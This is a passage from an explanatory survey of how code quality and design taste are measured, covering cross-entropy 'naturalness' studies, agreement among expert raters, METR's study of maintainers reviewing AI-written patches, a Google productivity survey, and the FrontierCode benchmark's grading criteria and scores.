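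The samples in the last two rows are too small to show that code structure no longer matters for strong agents. Claude Code broke healthy programs 27 percent less often than unhealthy ones, which is close to Qwen's 31 percent. But so few of its refactorings failed that the data are compatible with anything from a 59 percent reduction to a 31 percent increase. In most cases, Claude Code only renamed variables and tidied the layout, which left CodeHealth unchanged and was unlikely to break anything. CodeHealth can miss the benefit of such edits, since a better variable name can make code much easier to follow without removing any code smells.

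If agents like these become the main maintainers, the advantage of healthy code may shrink in absolute terms even if the relative advantage remains. The rates in the table imply about 86 more failures per 1,000 refactorings on unhealthy code than on healthy code for Qwen, and 14 more for Claude Code. Tests would catch these particular failures, so a team would mostly pay for another attempt. Whether to improve the code first then depends on the price of those attempts and on how many other failures the team's tests would miss. A threshold such as 9 was chosen with human readers in mind and may not be the right one for agents. Borg and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's safer range might begin nearer 8, and any such figure would need rechecking for each new generation of models.

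The experiment also leaves out the conditions in which structure should matter most to an agent. Each program was a single short file that fits easily into a model's working context, and the task was to rearrange code rather than add a feature. An agent changing a large system has to find every place the change affects, as the maintainer does with the scattered warning lines. It may search faster than a person and still miss one. Even when every test eventually passes, bad structure might make the agent spend more time searching and computing, and a count of broken refactorings would not measure that extra time.

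## Measuring whether code is idiomatic

Structural metrics mostly score code by itself, but whether code is idiomatic depends on how other people write it, and a project's habits can differ from those of the language's users in general. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) classifies the rules that developers write for the AI features of the programming environment Cursor. One rule requires code to use React, a library for building web interfaces, through a WordPress package called `@wordpress/element` instead of importing it directly. Most React programmers import it directly, so idiomatic React code would break this project's convention.

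A project can write such a rule down, but many conventions exist only as habits. Researchers have tried to measure these habits statistically, by estimating how predictable a piece of code is to someone who has seen a lot of similar code.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model, in the broad sense, is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a name, keyword or symbol) given the tokens before it. The simplest kind is an n-gram model, which uses only the previous n − 1 tokens and estimates the probability by counting. If a sequence of three tokens occurs 200 times in the training code and `<<` follows it 50 times, a 4-gram model gives `<<` a probability of 0.25 after that sequence. A sequence missing from the training code would get a probability of zero, so practical models reserve a little probability for unseen sequences.

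The surprise of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over a piece of code with N tokens:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the cross-entropy. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Researchers call code with low cross-entropy "natural".

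The two `LOG_WARNING()` patches make a short example. They are identical up to the end of the first quoted string, so only the tokens after it matter. The probabilities below are invented, and every quoted string counts as the same token.

| | Remaining tokens | Invented probabilities | Total surprise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | `<<`, string, `;` | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits | 1.33 bits |
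| Stray `std::cerr` | `;`, `std::cerr`, `<<`, string, `;` | 0.5, 0.125, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6 bits | 1.20 bits |

The patch with the worse design has the lower cross-entropy. Its continuation is less likely as a whole, but it includes a `<<` that is practically certain after `std::cerr`, which lowers the average. Other probabilities could reverse this result, but in any case a model trained on the project before the change would give the name `LOG_WARNING` a low probability in both patches, because no earlier code used it. The measure penalises every new abstraction in this way, good or bad.

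### Regularity within a project

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, first showed that such models work well on code. They trained n-gram models on 90 percent of each of ten Java projects and two standard collections of English text, then measured cross-entropy on the rest. As the n-grams got longer, cross-entropy for English fell from about 10 bits to just under 8. For Java it fell much lower, to under 2 bits in some cases. These figures correspond to a perplexity of about 250 options per token for English and fewer than four for those Java cases.

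Some of this regularity could come from Java's strict grammar. To check, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. If grammar explained all of the regularity, each project would be as predictable from another project's code as from its own, but every project was more predictable from its own. Projects therefore have measurable habits of their own even when they share a language, and the training code determines which meaning of "idiomatic" the score reflects. A model trained on many projects measures fit with the wider language community, while one trained on a single repository measures consistency with that repository.

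In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) turned the second kind of score into a tool called Naturalize. For a given variable, it tries other names that appear in similar contexts elsewhere in the project and suggests one if the model scores it as clearly less surprising than the current name. They tested whether the tool could recover the names in existing code after learning only from the project's other files. Even when they set it to offer suggestions at half of all opportunities, the original name was among its top suggestions 94 percent of the time.

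That figure measures agreement with what the programmers had already written, and a project can use poor names consistently. Allamanis and colleagues also point out that readers can often infer from a rare name that the code does something unusual, so they designed the tool to leave unusual names alone in unusual contexts. A measure that treated all surprising code as faulty would penalize these useful names.

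### Reviewers and unfamiliar code

Reviewers care about conventions. In a random sample of 169 code reviews at Microsoft, Allamanis and colleagues found comments about conventions in 38 percent and about naming in 24 percent. In one case, a reviewer objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` conveyed too little, and the programmer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. The researchers also sent 18 patches based on Naturalize's suggestions to five popular open-source projects. The maintainers accepted 14 of them according to the paper's abstract, or 12 according to a later section.

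*Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used language models to compare proposed changes with the existing code of the projects that received them. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the existing code than accepted ones, and less similar changes were more likely to get a thorough review. More experienced contributors also wrote code that was more similar to the project's.

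Newcomers write less familiar code, but maintainers may reject it because they trust newcomers less or because newcomers misunderstand what the project needs. A change that adds something new will also contain unfamiliar code, even if its author knows the conventions well. Surprise may therefore predict rejection without causing it. The extra reviewing is real work, but it happens before the merge and is weak evidence of how hard the code will be to change a year later.

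### Surprise and bugs

The best evidence linking surprising code to later problems concerns bugs. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) studied 7,139 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects. They treated the lines each fix removed as buggy and found them significantly more surprising than other lines. The effect was stronger for short pieces of buggy code and for bugs that developers fixed quickly.

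A 2015 preprint of the study reports the strength of the link for a slightly larger set of 8,296 fixes. When a fix removed no more than two lines from a file, those lines were about 1.7 bits, or 0.56 standard deviations, more surprising than other code. Including fixes that removed up to 30 lines reduced the difference to 0.8 bits, or 0.26 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random other line about 57 percent of the time when those larger fixes are included, compared with 50 percent by chance.

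That can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by surprise alone and inspected the top 5 percent, they did 17 percent better than by picking lines at random. When they also considered the type of statement and how often that type had been buggy before, they did more than twice as well as by picking at random.

Two of their cases show why surprise catches some bugs and misses others. In Netty, a networking library, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. Correcting the line lowered its surprise from 6.0 bits per token to 1.3. In the other case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line had low surprise because the project already contained the same line, and the fix raised the surprise by 5.75 bits. Low surprise is therefore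 weak evidence that copied code is correct.

Fixing bugs is also only one part of maintenance work. None of these four studies measured how long people take to read or change code. Allamanis and colleagues write that names and formatting determine readability and therefore maintainability, which is plausible, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. There is little direct evidence that idiomatic code is faster to understand or change. A convincing experiment would time maintainers making the same change to two versions of the same code, identical in design and behaviour but different in how closely they follow the project's conventions. Without such results, a low cross-entropy shows that code looks familiar, but not how much time that familiarity saves.

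### AI-written code

Cross-entropy is also a problematic measure for AI-written code because the models that write it were trained to predict the next token in existing code, which lowers cross-entropy. Their output therefore tends to look probable whether or not its design is good. If nearly all patches have low surprise, the score does little to distinguish them.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, tested how predictable such code is. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source repositories. They then gave AI models each function's description and signature (its name and parameters) and had them write their own version. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

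The AI functions were about half as long as the human versions. In Python, they averaged 6.6 lines, compared with 12.8. This gave them better scores on the Maintainability Index in every language, but Improta and colleagues warn against reading this as better engineering, because they think the models left out work such as error handling and unusual cases. They looked for defects only with static analysis, which examines code without running it, so a function missing much of its required behavior could still appear free of defects.

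They then trained a separate n-gram model on each author's code and tested it on other code by the same author. In Python, DeepSeek's code was more predictable than human code (4.31 bits per token against 5.06), but GPT-3.5's was less predictable, at 5.26. Much of the variation came from names. When the researchers replaced all names and literal values with labels such as "variable" or "function", human code became the least predictable in all three languages, because the AI functions followed a narrower set of templates. In Python, human code had about 0.95 bits per token, while the AI models' code had between 0.75 and 0.82.

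The AI models' templates also resembled one another. An n-gram model trained on Python from any one of the AI models had a perplexity of 88 or 89 on human Python, compared with about 33 for one trained on human code. The model trained on GPT-3.5's code predicted DeepSeek's code better than it predicted GPT-3.5's own. Grouping authors by similarity separated human code from all the AI code in every language.

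These results show that the AI code was repetitive, which is different from being idiomatic. The score compared each author's code with that author's other work, so a programmer with strange but consistent habits would also score well. The AI models also never saw the repositories, so they had little chance to follow the local conventions. These models are old, and a current coding agent can read the surrounding files before it writes anything, so it may follow those conventions much better.

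The relationship between surprise and defects, adjusted for length, is the most useful result for judging the measure. The correlations below use code with names masked. A positive number means that more surprising code had more defects.

| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.14 | near 0 |

In human code, less predictable functions tended to have more defects, as Ray and colleagues found, but the link is very weak. The OpenAI models followed the same pattern. It reversed for DeepSeek and for Qwen's Python, where the most predictable functions had the most defects. In C, all the correlations were close to zero or slightly positive. The correlations are small throughout, and the "defects" are warnings from static analysis tools, many of them minor. Qwen's result reversed because much of its predictable code was boilerplate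 with unused arguments, which the tools flagged about 213,000 times in its Python, compared with 27,000 times in the human versions. Since the prompts supplied the human author's parameters, many of these functions probably ignored an input that the original had used.

A threshold for surprise chosen on human code may therefore not work on AI code, and one chosen for one model may not suit the next. In the study by Borg and colleagues, perplexity was also a weaker predictor than CodeHealth of which programs AI models would break. Using low perplexity as a training target could do harm, because repeating a block the project already contains is about the least surprising thing a model can write.

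### Whether agents follow a project's conventions

A more direct approach is to write the conventions down and check whether an agent follows them. Many projects now keep instruction files for agents, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that 74 percent of the projects' instructions included rules about code conventions and quality, the most common subject. But projects disagree about how much style matters. Among those with rules for code review, about 7 percent ask reviewers to check style and about 8 percent ask them not to nitpick it.

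Evidence on whether agents follow project conventions is still limited. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) summarises the earlier studies. Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests from agents needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. Hora and Robbes found that agents added mocks, which are simplified stand-ins for real components, in 36 percent of the commits where they worked on tests, compared with 26 percent for other authors. Adding mocks breaks a convention only in projects that discourage them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents resolve issues. Files written by developers slightly raised the success rate and files written by language models slightly lowered it, while costs rose by about 20 percent. The success rate does not measure whether agents obeyed the style rules. Another benchmark measures compliance directly, with four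 agents and 106 issues, but it covers policies on AI contributions, such as bans and disclosure requirements.

Some rules are also hard to check afterwards. For example, an instruction to run the tests before finishing may leave no trace in the code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) concentrates on norms that a program can check. It introduces 121 coding tasks with two kinds of automated test, one for whether the code does what the task requires and one for whether it follows the repository's norms for implementation, testing and documentation. Keeping the two results separate shows which patches work but ignore those norms.

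Such a check could easily catch a stray `std::cerr` in a project that already routed its warnings through a helper. In the jsonschema task, the repository had no such convention, because the patch introduced the helper. The agent had to decide how future code should print warnings, and comparing its choice with past code could not show which option was better.

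## How far expert ratings agree and what they predict

In the jsonschema task, a maintainer judged that a long warning belongs in a single call, which no comparison with past code could have shown. Asking experts is the most natural way to measure taste, and researchers often judge automated measures by how well they match expert opinion. This only works if experts largely agree and their ratings predict how much effort later work will take. There is much more research on agreement than on prediction.

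### Readability ratings by students

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, collected 12,000 ratings from 120 students at the University of Virginia. Each student scored the same 100 Java snippets from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The snippets averaged under eight lines and each contained three simple statements. Buse and Weimer left "readability" undefined because they wanted the students' own intuitions.

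The average Cohen's kappa between each student's scores and the most common score for each snippet was only 0.18. Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement, so it is lowered when some students score more generously than others. Comparing rankings avoids both problems. The average correlation between one student's ranking and the ranking by average score was 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (The Shape of Code, 2012) reanalyzed the same data and found very little agreement between individual pairs of students but good agreement between the combined rankings of each year group.

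A simple model shows how both can be true. Treat each student's scores as a view that all the students share plus a personal part unrelated to anyone else's. If two students' scores correlate at r, one student's scores will correlate with the average of a very large group at about the square root of r. The figure of 0.55 therefore implies that two random students correlate at about 0.55² ≈ 0.30. Averaging cancels much of the personal part, so the averages of two separate panels of k students should correlate at:

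k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per panel | Correlation between two panels | Best possible score for a measure tested against one panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The last column is the noise ceiling, which is the square root of the middle column. A tool that captured the students' shared view perfectly would correlate at only 0.55 with a single student, because it could not predict the personal part of that student's ratings.

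The noise ceiling also affects claims that a tool beats human judges. Buse and Weimer trained a model on surface features such as line length and the number of names per line. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with the average ratings, compared with 0.55 for the typical student. They describe the metric as "just as good" as a human, which is true of one human, but by the formula above, a panel of ten students would have reached about 0.9. The snippets were also too short to show any design, so the students were mostly judging layout and wording.

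### Professional ratings of Java classes

Professionals rating whole classes might agree more. For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) recruited 70 software analysts, researchers and engineers from organisations including Airbus, BMW, Facebook and Oracle. Their 1,976 ratings produced final labels for 519 classes from nine open-source and commercial Java projects, with at least three people rating each class. Participants used a four-point scale to show how strongly they agreed that the code was easy to read, clear in meaning, complex, in need of splitting up and, overall, maintainable.

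Schnappinger and colleagues compared the answers of each pair of people who had rated the same class. In 73.4 percent of these 2,872 pairs, the answers differed on at least one of five questions. A one-point difference on a single question was enough to count, so this figure can be high even when raters mostly agree. If the questions were independent, raters who matched 77 percent of the time on each question would still differ on at least one in about 73 percent of pairs. A better indicator is that 17.2 percent of pairs differed by more than one point per question on average.

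One class received nearly opposite ratings on every question. It had both simple and complex methods, and unclear variable names but good documentation, so raters could find evidence for both high and low ratings. Goedecke's account of taste would predict this disagreement, because a maintainer who relies on documentation and one who relies on names could both be right about how hard the class would be for them.

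Raters who share a background seem to agree more. Among raters from one company, only 9.9 percent of pairs had large differences. Anda's *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* reports that earlier research found little agreement among experts judging code they had not developed, but high reliability within development teams. Colleagues may agree more because they understand the code's purpose better, or because they have learned the same preferences.

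Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) reports that Mika Mäntylä found evaluators agreed most about whether code contained simple smells and much less about whether to refactor it. The decision to refactor is closer to design judgment, because it depends on what the evaluator expects to happen to the code.

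To get one label per class, Schnappinger and colleagues combined the ratings with an algorithm that gives more weight to reliable raters. It estimates each rater's reliability from how well their ratings match the others'. This is sensible if most errors are careless, but an expert who often noticed problems the others missed would be scored as unreliable and given less weight. The final label was "maintainable" for 78 percent of the classes.

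### Metrics compared with expert ratings

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* tested several measures against these labels, using the 304 classes from open-source projects. The AUC in the table is the probability that a measure ranks a random maintainable file above a random unmaintainable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns show how well each measure identified the files the experts considered hard to maintain.

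| Measure | AUC | Share of hard files it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the ratings | 0.97 | 81% | 83% |
| CodeHealth | 0.95 | 77% | 89% |
| Line count (more than 275) | 0.95 | 71% | 87% |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 | 55% | 64% |
| SonarQube repair time | 0.86 | 50% | 75% |
| Average expert | 0.83 | – | – |
| SonarQube maintainability rating | 0.60 | 12% | 11% |

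CodeHealth was only slightly better than a line count at identifying files that were hard to maintain. About 66 of the 304 files were. Based on the reported percentages, CodeHealth found about 51 of them and wrongly flagged six other files, while the line count found about 47 and wrongly flagged seven. The people who made the comparison have ties to CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, so they had no incentive to make the line count look good. They argue that CodeHealth is still more useful because it shows developers what to fix.

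SonarQube's rating did badly because it divides estimated repair time by the estimated time to write the file, which penalises very short files. One five-line class got a D for three minor violations, although the experts considered it maintainable.

Length may be a good reason for a low rating, since file size was also one of the best predictors of recorded effort in the study by Sjøberg and colleagues. The rating task also made length more important, because one of the five statements was that the code should be split up, and the raters saw one class at a time, so they could not judge coupling between classes. The ratings therefore do not show that experts look only at length. Schnappinger and colleagues also favoured classes with unusual metrics when choosing what to rate, and extreme cases are easier for a metric to separate. Every measure in the table might do worse on a random sample.

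Five of the six measures beat the average expert, but this doesn't show that they are better at measuring maintainability, because each expert's own preferences count as errors when the standard is the consensus, as they did for the students. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* reports that the average expert agreed with the consensus in 70 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the top three measures. That comparison is probably unfair to the expert. The expert's other reported scores imply about 81 percent agreement on whether a file was maintainable, so the 70 percent presumably counts exact matches on the four-point scale.

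### METR's study of maintainers

Ratings on a scale have no consequences for the rater. Deciding whether to merge a patch is closer to a maintainer's ordinary work, and Lu and colleagues define good code by that decision. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

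METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged for the same issues. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what wrote each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed, especially if they recognised a human patch from their own project.

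The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as in a normal review, with two main differences. They had no automated testing or style-checking tools, because each patch applied to an old version of the project, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

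The maintainers accepted about 68 percent of the human patches, even though all of them had already been merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. The approximate averages below follow from these two gaps.

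| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Acceptance divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI patches, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's.

Poor taste explains only part of the gap. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue properly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that a meaningful share of rejections were for basic functional errors. Better tests could catch many of these errors without measuring taste.

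The reasons also changed from one model to the next, which a test score alone would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in the patches that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

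METR also estimated that the maintainer scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. This result is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way. The gap may be widening, but these data don't establish that it is.

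The agents had one attempt at each issue and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, and that the study does not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Stronger agents have come out since, so the gap may be quite different now.

### What the 68 percent baseline shows

Other maintainers had already approved all 47 human patches, yet the reviewers rejected about 15 of them. If this rate is right, reviewers would accept only about 68 percent of patches from a model whose code was exactly as good as merged human code. Several explanations for the rejections are plausible, but METR's data can't show how many came from random disagreement between reviewers.

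Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Every human patch in the sample had already passed one reviewer, and some borderline ones may have done so by luck. A second, equally strict reviewer would then reject a few of them. The maintainers also judged how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90 percent. Many of the rejected patches were therefore probably close to mergeable, and requiring a yes or no answer made small differences look large.

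Standards may also have risen since the patches were merged, so a maintainer today might reasonably reject code that the project accepted years ago. Reviewers could also have been more cautious because they lacked test tools and because they were paid a bonus if peers considered their reviews high quality. If they recognised some of the human patches, however, that probably raised the acceptance rate.

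Dividing by 0.68 is enough if the result is read as a relative rate, whatever the cause. A score of 50 percent then means that maintainers accepted a model's patches half as often as human patches that had been merged. METR draws a stronger conclusion, that roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would not be merged even after adjusting for noise. This requires an assumption about how often maintainers wrongly accept patches as well as how often they wrongly reject them.

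Suppose a share t of a model's patches are good enough to merge, that reviewers accept good patches 68 percent of the time, and that they accept bad ones at a rate f:

acceptance rate = 0.68 × t + f × (1 − t)

Dividing by 0.68 gives the correct t only if reviewers never accept a bad patch (f = 0). With an acceptance rate of 34 percent, t is then 50 percent. If reviewers accept 10 percent of bad patches, t falls to 41 percent, and if they accept 20 percent, to 29 percent. Noise that causes reviewers to reject good patches probably also causes them to accept some bad ones, so in this respect the adjustment probably overstates how many of the models' patches are good.

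If the 15 human patches were rejected because the projects' standards have risen, the reviewers made no mistake, and the unadjusted rate is the better estimate of what they would merge today. The adjusted rate would still be a fair comparison with past human work. Missing tools cause no problem if they lower acceptance of human and AI patches by the same proportion, but nobody knows whether they do.

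The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were 55 percent and about 30 points if it were 81 percent. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as about 39 percent, so the main finding holds despite this uncertainty.

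The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also remains under a more lenient standard. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of human patches met that standard, but the AI scores were still roughly half of those based on tests. Maintainers' fussiness about final details therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

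METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so the study gives no kappa for merge decisions. A follow-up could measure the noise in those decisions directly by having two maintainers review the same patches independently. It could also include some recently merged human patches, with the usual test tools available, to help show how much the age of the code and the missing tools matter.

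### Perceived quality and productivity at Google

Even if experts agreed perfectly on which patches to merge, that would not show that the accepted patches are easier to maintain. Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022), in *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google*, examined whether engineers work faster when they think their code is better. Google surveys its engineers regularly, so the researchers could compare 2,139 engineers' answers with their own answers from nine months earlier. This rules out explanations based on stable differences between people, such as skill or cheerfulness.

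Of 39 possible influences on productivity, satisfaction with a project's code quality had the strongest standardised association with it. A change from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" went with a 10.5 percent increase in self-rated productivity. But both ratings came from the same person in the same survey, so a frustrating few months could lower an engineer's opinion of both the code and their own work, even if the code hasn't changed. Comparing each engineer's answers across surveys does not remove this problem, because moods and circumstances also change between surveys.

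Cheng and colleagues therefore did another analysis with 3,389 engineers, measuring productivity from the company's logs so that only code quality was self-reported. The same full change in satisfaction was followed by a 10 percent drop in the typical time spent actively coding each change (p = 0.03). In the paper's table of results, the time between sending a change for review and merging it also fell by 22 percent, but that figure is given for deployment in the text. The analysis found no significant effect on how many changes or lines of code the engineers produced.

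This is better evidence, since time logs do not depend on an engineer's mood when answering a survey. The researchers found no sign of the reverse effect, in which productive engineers have more time to improve their code, and concluded that better code quality causes higher productivity. However, they measured the change in satisfaction from the third quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019, and the change in productivity from the third quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. These periods mostly overlap, so productivity could have improved before satisfaction did. Some engineers may also have moved to simpler projects, where they liked the code more and finished each change sooner.

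The survey question was about whole projects the engineers worked on every day. The results therefore give some reason to trust the opinions of people who know a codebase well, but little evidence of how well a reviewer can judge one unfamiliar patch.

### Ratings and recorded maintenance work

A more direct test is to collect ratings first and then record the work or defects that follow. Buse and Weimer did something similar, using their readability model in place of the students' ratings. In 12 open-source projects, they looked for functions with at least one line whose most recent change had a log message mentioning a bug. The model classed about half of these functions as less readable. After Buse and Weimer balanced the numbers of functions with and without such a line, 92 percent of the functions that the model classed as less readable had one. Length may explain part of this association,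 because longer functions have more lines that somebody might have fixed and more chances to contain a very long line, which lowers the readability score. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the model's scores correlated at most weakly with cyclomatic complexity, which rises with length. Some of the fixes came before the version that the model scored, so this is only partly a test of prediction.

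Schnappinger and colleagues hoped that others would compare their experts' ratings with later maintenance effort. They included old releases, such as the 2010 version of the diagram editor ArgoUML, so that there would be a later history to examine. However, *Ghost Echoes Revealed* reports that, according to ArgoUML's lead maintainer, its product code did not change between 2010 and 2020. The other projects may be more useful for this comparison.

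The most direct comparison uses the four Java systems, built to the same specification, that Sjøberg and colleagues timed developers maintaining. Before that work began, Anda had two experienced Java consultants assess the systems independently, using criteria they chose themselves. The consultants reached very similar conclusions. Anda also ranked the systems by structural metrics such as class size and coupling.

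| System | Cost to build | Expert criteria met (of 11) | Rank by experts | Rank by metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €25,370 | 11 | 1 | 2–3 |
| B | €51,860 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| C | €18,020 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | €61,070 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

A and B were about equally easy to change according to the metrics, but the experts rated B much worse. B was the largest system, and although its average coupling was fairly low, the experts considered its design far too complicated for what it did. They could compare the design with the size of the problem, a comparison the metrics did not include.

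Yamashita and Counsell compared these assessments and a count of code smells against the hours and defects recorded when developers later changed the systems. Expert judgment was the most accurate. The smell counts depended heavily on system size, and dividing them by lines of code overcorrected, making system B look better than it was. The smells still helped find some critical code that the experts had overlooked.

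This is encouraging for measuring taste by asking experts, because the outcome was actual maintenance work. But the comparison covered only four small systems, and a random ordering of them would be exactly right one time in 24. The consultants also read whole systems with the same functionality, which made the effects of different designs easier to see, whereas a reviewer of a single patch rarely has an alternative to compare it with.

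The experts' forecasts also depended on how much the system would have to change. They thought C would be manageable for small changes because it was small, but that large extensions were unrealistic. They preferred A overall but expected D to do better if the system had to change a lot. These forecasts fit Beck's point that coupling matters only with respect to a particular change. Later work can also prove such forecasts wrong. METR's maintainers and the raters in the Schnappinger dataset did not have to say which future changes they had in mind, so their verdicts are harder to check against later work.

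## Benchmarks that grade design and code quality

METR's maintainers judged each patch individually, which is slow, and other maintainers might have decided differently. A benchmark records the judgment once, in a form that a program or a language model can apply to any number of patches. It can use criteria written by experts, tests that inspect the structure of the code, or comparisons between an AI's changes and those a project's developers once made. This makes the grades easier to repeat, but they still depend on the taste of whoever wrote the criteria or tests or made the original changes.

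### FrontierCode's criteria

More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, and Lu and colleagues say each task took over 40 hours. The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, much as a new contributor would, and has to infer the rest.

FrontierCode scores a patch by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, but a patch that misses any blocker scores zero. It uses ordinary tests and the project's own build and style checks wherever they can settle a criterion, and other kinds of check for the rest.

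A reverse test runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't have detected the problem the agent had to fix. This check is objective and easy to run, but weak tests can satisfy it. The original jsonschema code has no `LOG_WARNING()` helper, so any test program that calls the helper fails there, even if the program never checks what the helper prints.

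Scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that an edit stays within a particular function. These limits penalise an agent that rewrites half a module to fix one line. They also reflect the maintainer's view of how large the change should be, so limits set too close to the maintainer's own solution will reject a sound one that needs a larger change.

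Fixed tests have a similar problem when a task leaves the agent free to choose names. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the tests (or sometimes the application code) to the names and wording in the patch, then runs the tests as usual. For qualities that no test can check, such as readability or fit with the project's preferred architecture, a language model reads the patch and scores it against a written instruction. The patch meets the criterion if its score reaches a threshold.

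The maintainers also test their own criteria. Each maintainer tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria reject it. To calibrate the scoring, the maintainer writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100 percent. If a careless solution scores above a careful one, the weights need to change. This makes the scores match one maintainer's ordering. Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers and weights.

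### FrontierCode's scores in June and October 2026

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the hardest 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7 percent. Because the sets are nested, Opus's average on the easiest 50 tasks works out to about 87 percent, assuming the same reasoning setting was best on every set. The overall score therefore depends heavily on which tasks Lu and colleagues include.

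Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, replaced the tasks with larger ones from more projects. It compares eight models on the new version and its predecessor, version 1.1:

| | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
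| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

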